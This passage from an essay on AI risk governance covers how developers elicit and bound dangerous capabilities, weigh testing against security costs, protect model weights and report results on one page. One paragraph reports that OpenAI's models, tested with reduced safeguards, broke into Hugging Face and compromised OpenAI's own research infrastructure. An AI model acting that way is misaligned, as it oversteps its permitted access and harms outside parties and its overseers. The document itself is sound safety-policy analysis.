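Stelling and colleagues graded 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria. One criterion is whether the developer has justified that its elicitation is thorough enough to match what potential attackers would do. A developer gets full marks for explaining why its methods give an upper limit on what those attackers could achieve, with details such as the compute used for fine-tuning.

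| Developer | Score for matching attackers' elicitation |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 90% |
| Anthropic, Microsoft | 75% |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 | 50% |
| Amazon | 25% |
| Nvidia, xAI, Magic, Naver, Cohere | 0% |

OpenAI's 90% is generous, given that the company calls its own results a lower bound. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI that score for the range of elicitation methods it described. Anthropic and Microsoft lost marks because they acknowledged the need to match realistic attackers but gave no quantities. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, and the current version would probably score lower on this criterion because it no longer contains the instructions that earned the marks.

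The grades cover only written commitments, and Stelling and colleagues warn that a company may do more than it promises, or less. Anthropic, for example, found that it had done less in its policy's first year, when some of its evaluations left out basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. The company thought these omissions had probably not hidden much capability. But testers missed these simple steps under a policy that requires serious elicitation, so readers need to see what testers did.

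OpenAI's gpt-oss study is still a rare case of a developer training its own model for dangerous tasks and stating the attacker's budget. OpenAI was about to publish the gpt-oss weights. A closed model that somebody might steal should be tested the same way, but its developer has less reason to publish the results, especially if they are alarming.

Some recent decisions have relied less on precise measurement. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate the work of a junior AI researcher, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and depended on more subjective judgements than the company would like. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met its "Critical" threshold for hacking. OpenAI concluded that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without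 a person guiding each step.

For Astra, whether the estimate is a lower bound or a ceiling hardly matters to the main decision. If the model is already above the highest threshold, better elicitation can't move it into a higher category, though it might still show how quickly a thief could cause damage and which targets were most at risk.

### Whether to test every strong model for the worst case

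Some people think developers should imitate a well-funded thief for every strong model they train. The best argument for this is that less thorough tests can be badly wrong. In only two months, further training more than tripled the number of exploits that Z.ai's GLM model completed. A developer that had tested only the earlier version would have had little warning of the increase.

A large company can afford the computing, since a million dollars is half a percent of the cost of a $200 million training run. Experts and time are harder to find. A serious test in biology may need virologists who could be doing other work, a second team with different skills, and several months, by which time the developer may have a newer model. A company that had to do all this for every version would probably do much of it badly.

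Testing can also cause harm, and the risk is greatest with the most capable models, whose results matter most. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models that broke into Hugging Face were running with reduced safeguards so that OpenAI could test their full hacking ability. The models also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. In August 2026 the company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

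Developers could instead presume that every strong model is dangerous and guard it accordingly. This avoids the expense and hazard of testing, and it suits leading models because nobody can show the limits of what a state programme could do with them. But the presumption doesn't settle how much protection is enough. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, argues that security at the level of RAND's SL5 isn't currently possible. A developer that can't provide the protection it wants needs to know which dangers to deal with first. Under a blanket presumption, defenders also don't know whether to prepare for better malware or better laboratory advice.

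It seems best to combine the two approaches. Developers should presume that a state could push any leading model over the threshold, and run worst-case tests for the funded team when the result could change a decision. If the developer would otherwise pay for stronger security, a rough rule is that the test is worth running if

chance that it shows the security is unnecessary × cost of the security > cost of the test.

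Suppose stronger security costs $40 million a year and a thorough test costs $3 million. If there is a 20% chance that the test will show convincingly that the model is below the threshold, the expected saving is $8 million and the test is worth running. If the chance is only 5%, the expected saving is $2 million, and the developer should skip the test and pay for the security. The cost of the test should include the risk of an accident, which may be hard to put in dollars.

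But if a developer plans to rely on weaker security or to publish the weights, even a small chance that the test would prevent an irreversible mistake could justify spending far more than $3 million.

### Decisions that depend on the ceiling

The level of security should depend on who could reach the threshold by the stated date and how they might get the weights. If a small group could reach it, the developer has to worry about anyone who might steal the model and then sell, leak or lose it. If only a state programme could, the main concerns are theft by a state and resale to one. Security that stops ordinary criminals addresses only part of that risk. Marginal risk matters here too, since the state may already have an equally good model.

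A developer may find that it needs better security than it has. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set out useful steps for this situation. Anthropic could first use a quicker measure that gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network used for nothing else. If no such measure was enough, it would delete the weights. It would not train an equally capable model until the required security was in place. Deleting a model that cost $200 million would be painful, but Anthropic expected that this would rarely be necessary.

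The developer should make a separate decision about internal use, because a thief can steal a model long before customers see it. Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the Critical level requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. The estimate should cover the most dangerous version on the company's machines, which may be a helpful-only model or a copy trained for testing. The developer should have the security in place before it lets large numbers of staff or AI agents work with the model, since wider access creates more routes to the weights that it has to defend.

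Releasing the model through an API doesn't hand over the weights, so a high ceiling alone is not a reason to withhold the product. But the developer needs to check whether serving the model will put copies in more data centres or with partners whose security is weaker. The ceiling matters much more when deciding whether to publish the weights. If the developer cannot argue convincingly that the funded team would stay below the threshold, it should keep the weights private unless equally capable models are already freely available.

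When a decision relies heavily on a comparison with other models, more people should have to approve it. Anthropic requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, to approve a risk report that relies heavily on marginal risk. It also promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is small. Both rules would suit a decision about how to protect weights.

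After a theft, the developer has to decide quickly whom to warn and what to tell them, but it can prepare much of this in advance. Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to an attack with new chemical or biological weapons, work out how to detect them early, and share its recommendations with policymakers. If the stolen model is good at hacking, the most useful step may be giving trusted defenders access to the developer's own copy, so they can look for the flaws the thief would find. The ceiling for each kind of thief helps defenders estimate how much time they have. A state might be running the model within days, while a small group might need months or never manage it.

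### A one-page report

The people who make these decisions rarely read long technical studies, and outsiders may not be allowed to. A single page can give both groups the figures they need to question the conclusion. Scores, budgets and dates reveal little that would help an attacker, so the developer can usually publish them and keep the training data and detailed methods private. If the developer withholds anything else, it should say so and explain why.

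The example uses the same invented hacking test as before, with a measured score of 64% and a threshold of 70%. It assumes that the evaluators finished in December 2026 and that the price of compute falls by a factor of 1.5 each year.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | Whether the developer will treat the threshold as crossed, and for which thief | Crossed for the funded team |
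| Model | Exact version and any safeguards still in place | Release version with refusals removed |
| Thief | Skills, money, compute, data, time and other AI models | Ten engineers, $1 million for computing on this task, one year |
| Threshold | The score, and why it stands for real harm | 70% of 200 hacking tasks, with a comparison to professional hackers |
| Methods | Training, tools, scaffolds and attempts, including what failed | Training on similar tasks, repeated attempts and a second team |
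| Spending | Computing, staff hours and experts, beside what the thief could afford | $100,000 of computing, a tenth of the thief's budget |
| Measured score | Best result, with its uncertainty | 64%, with a 95% interval of 57% to 71% |
| Curves | How the score rises with spending, and whether it has levelled off | 8 points for each tenfold increase in compute, still rising |
| Margin | Each allowance added to the score, with the evidence for it | 8 points for the thief's larger budget and 1 for cheaper computing; nothing for new training methods |
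| Ceiling and date | The estimate, the date it runs to and the next review | About 73% by December 2027; review in June 2027 |
| Marginal risk | The best free model's ceiling for the same thief on the same date | 58% for the free model and 72% for this one in December 2026, so a theft would add 14 points |
| What would overturn the result | Specific findings that would raise or lower the estimate | Lower: a full $1 million attempt that levels off at 66%. Higher: a new training method that adds 10 points to a similar model |
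| Review | Who checked the work, what they could see and where they disagreed | An outside team read the failed runs and thought the allowance for new methods should not be zero |
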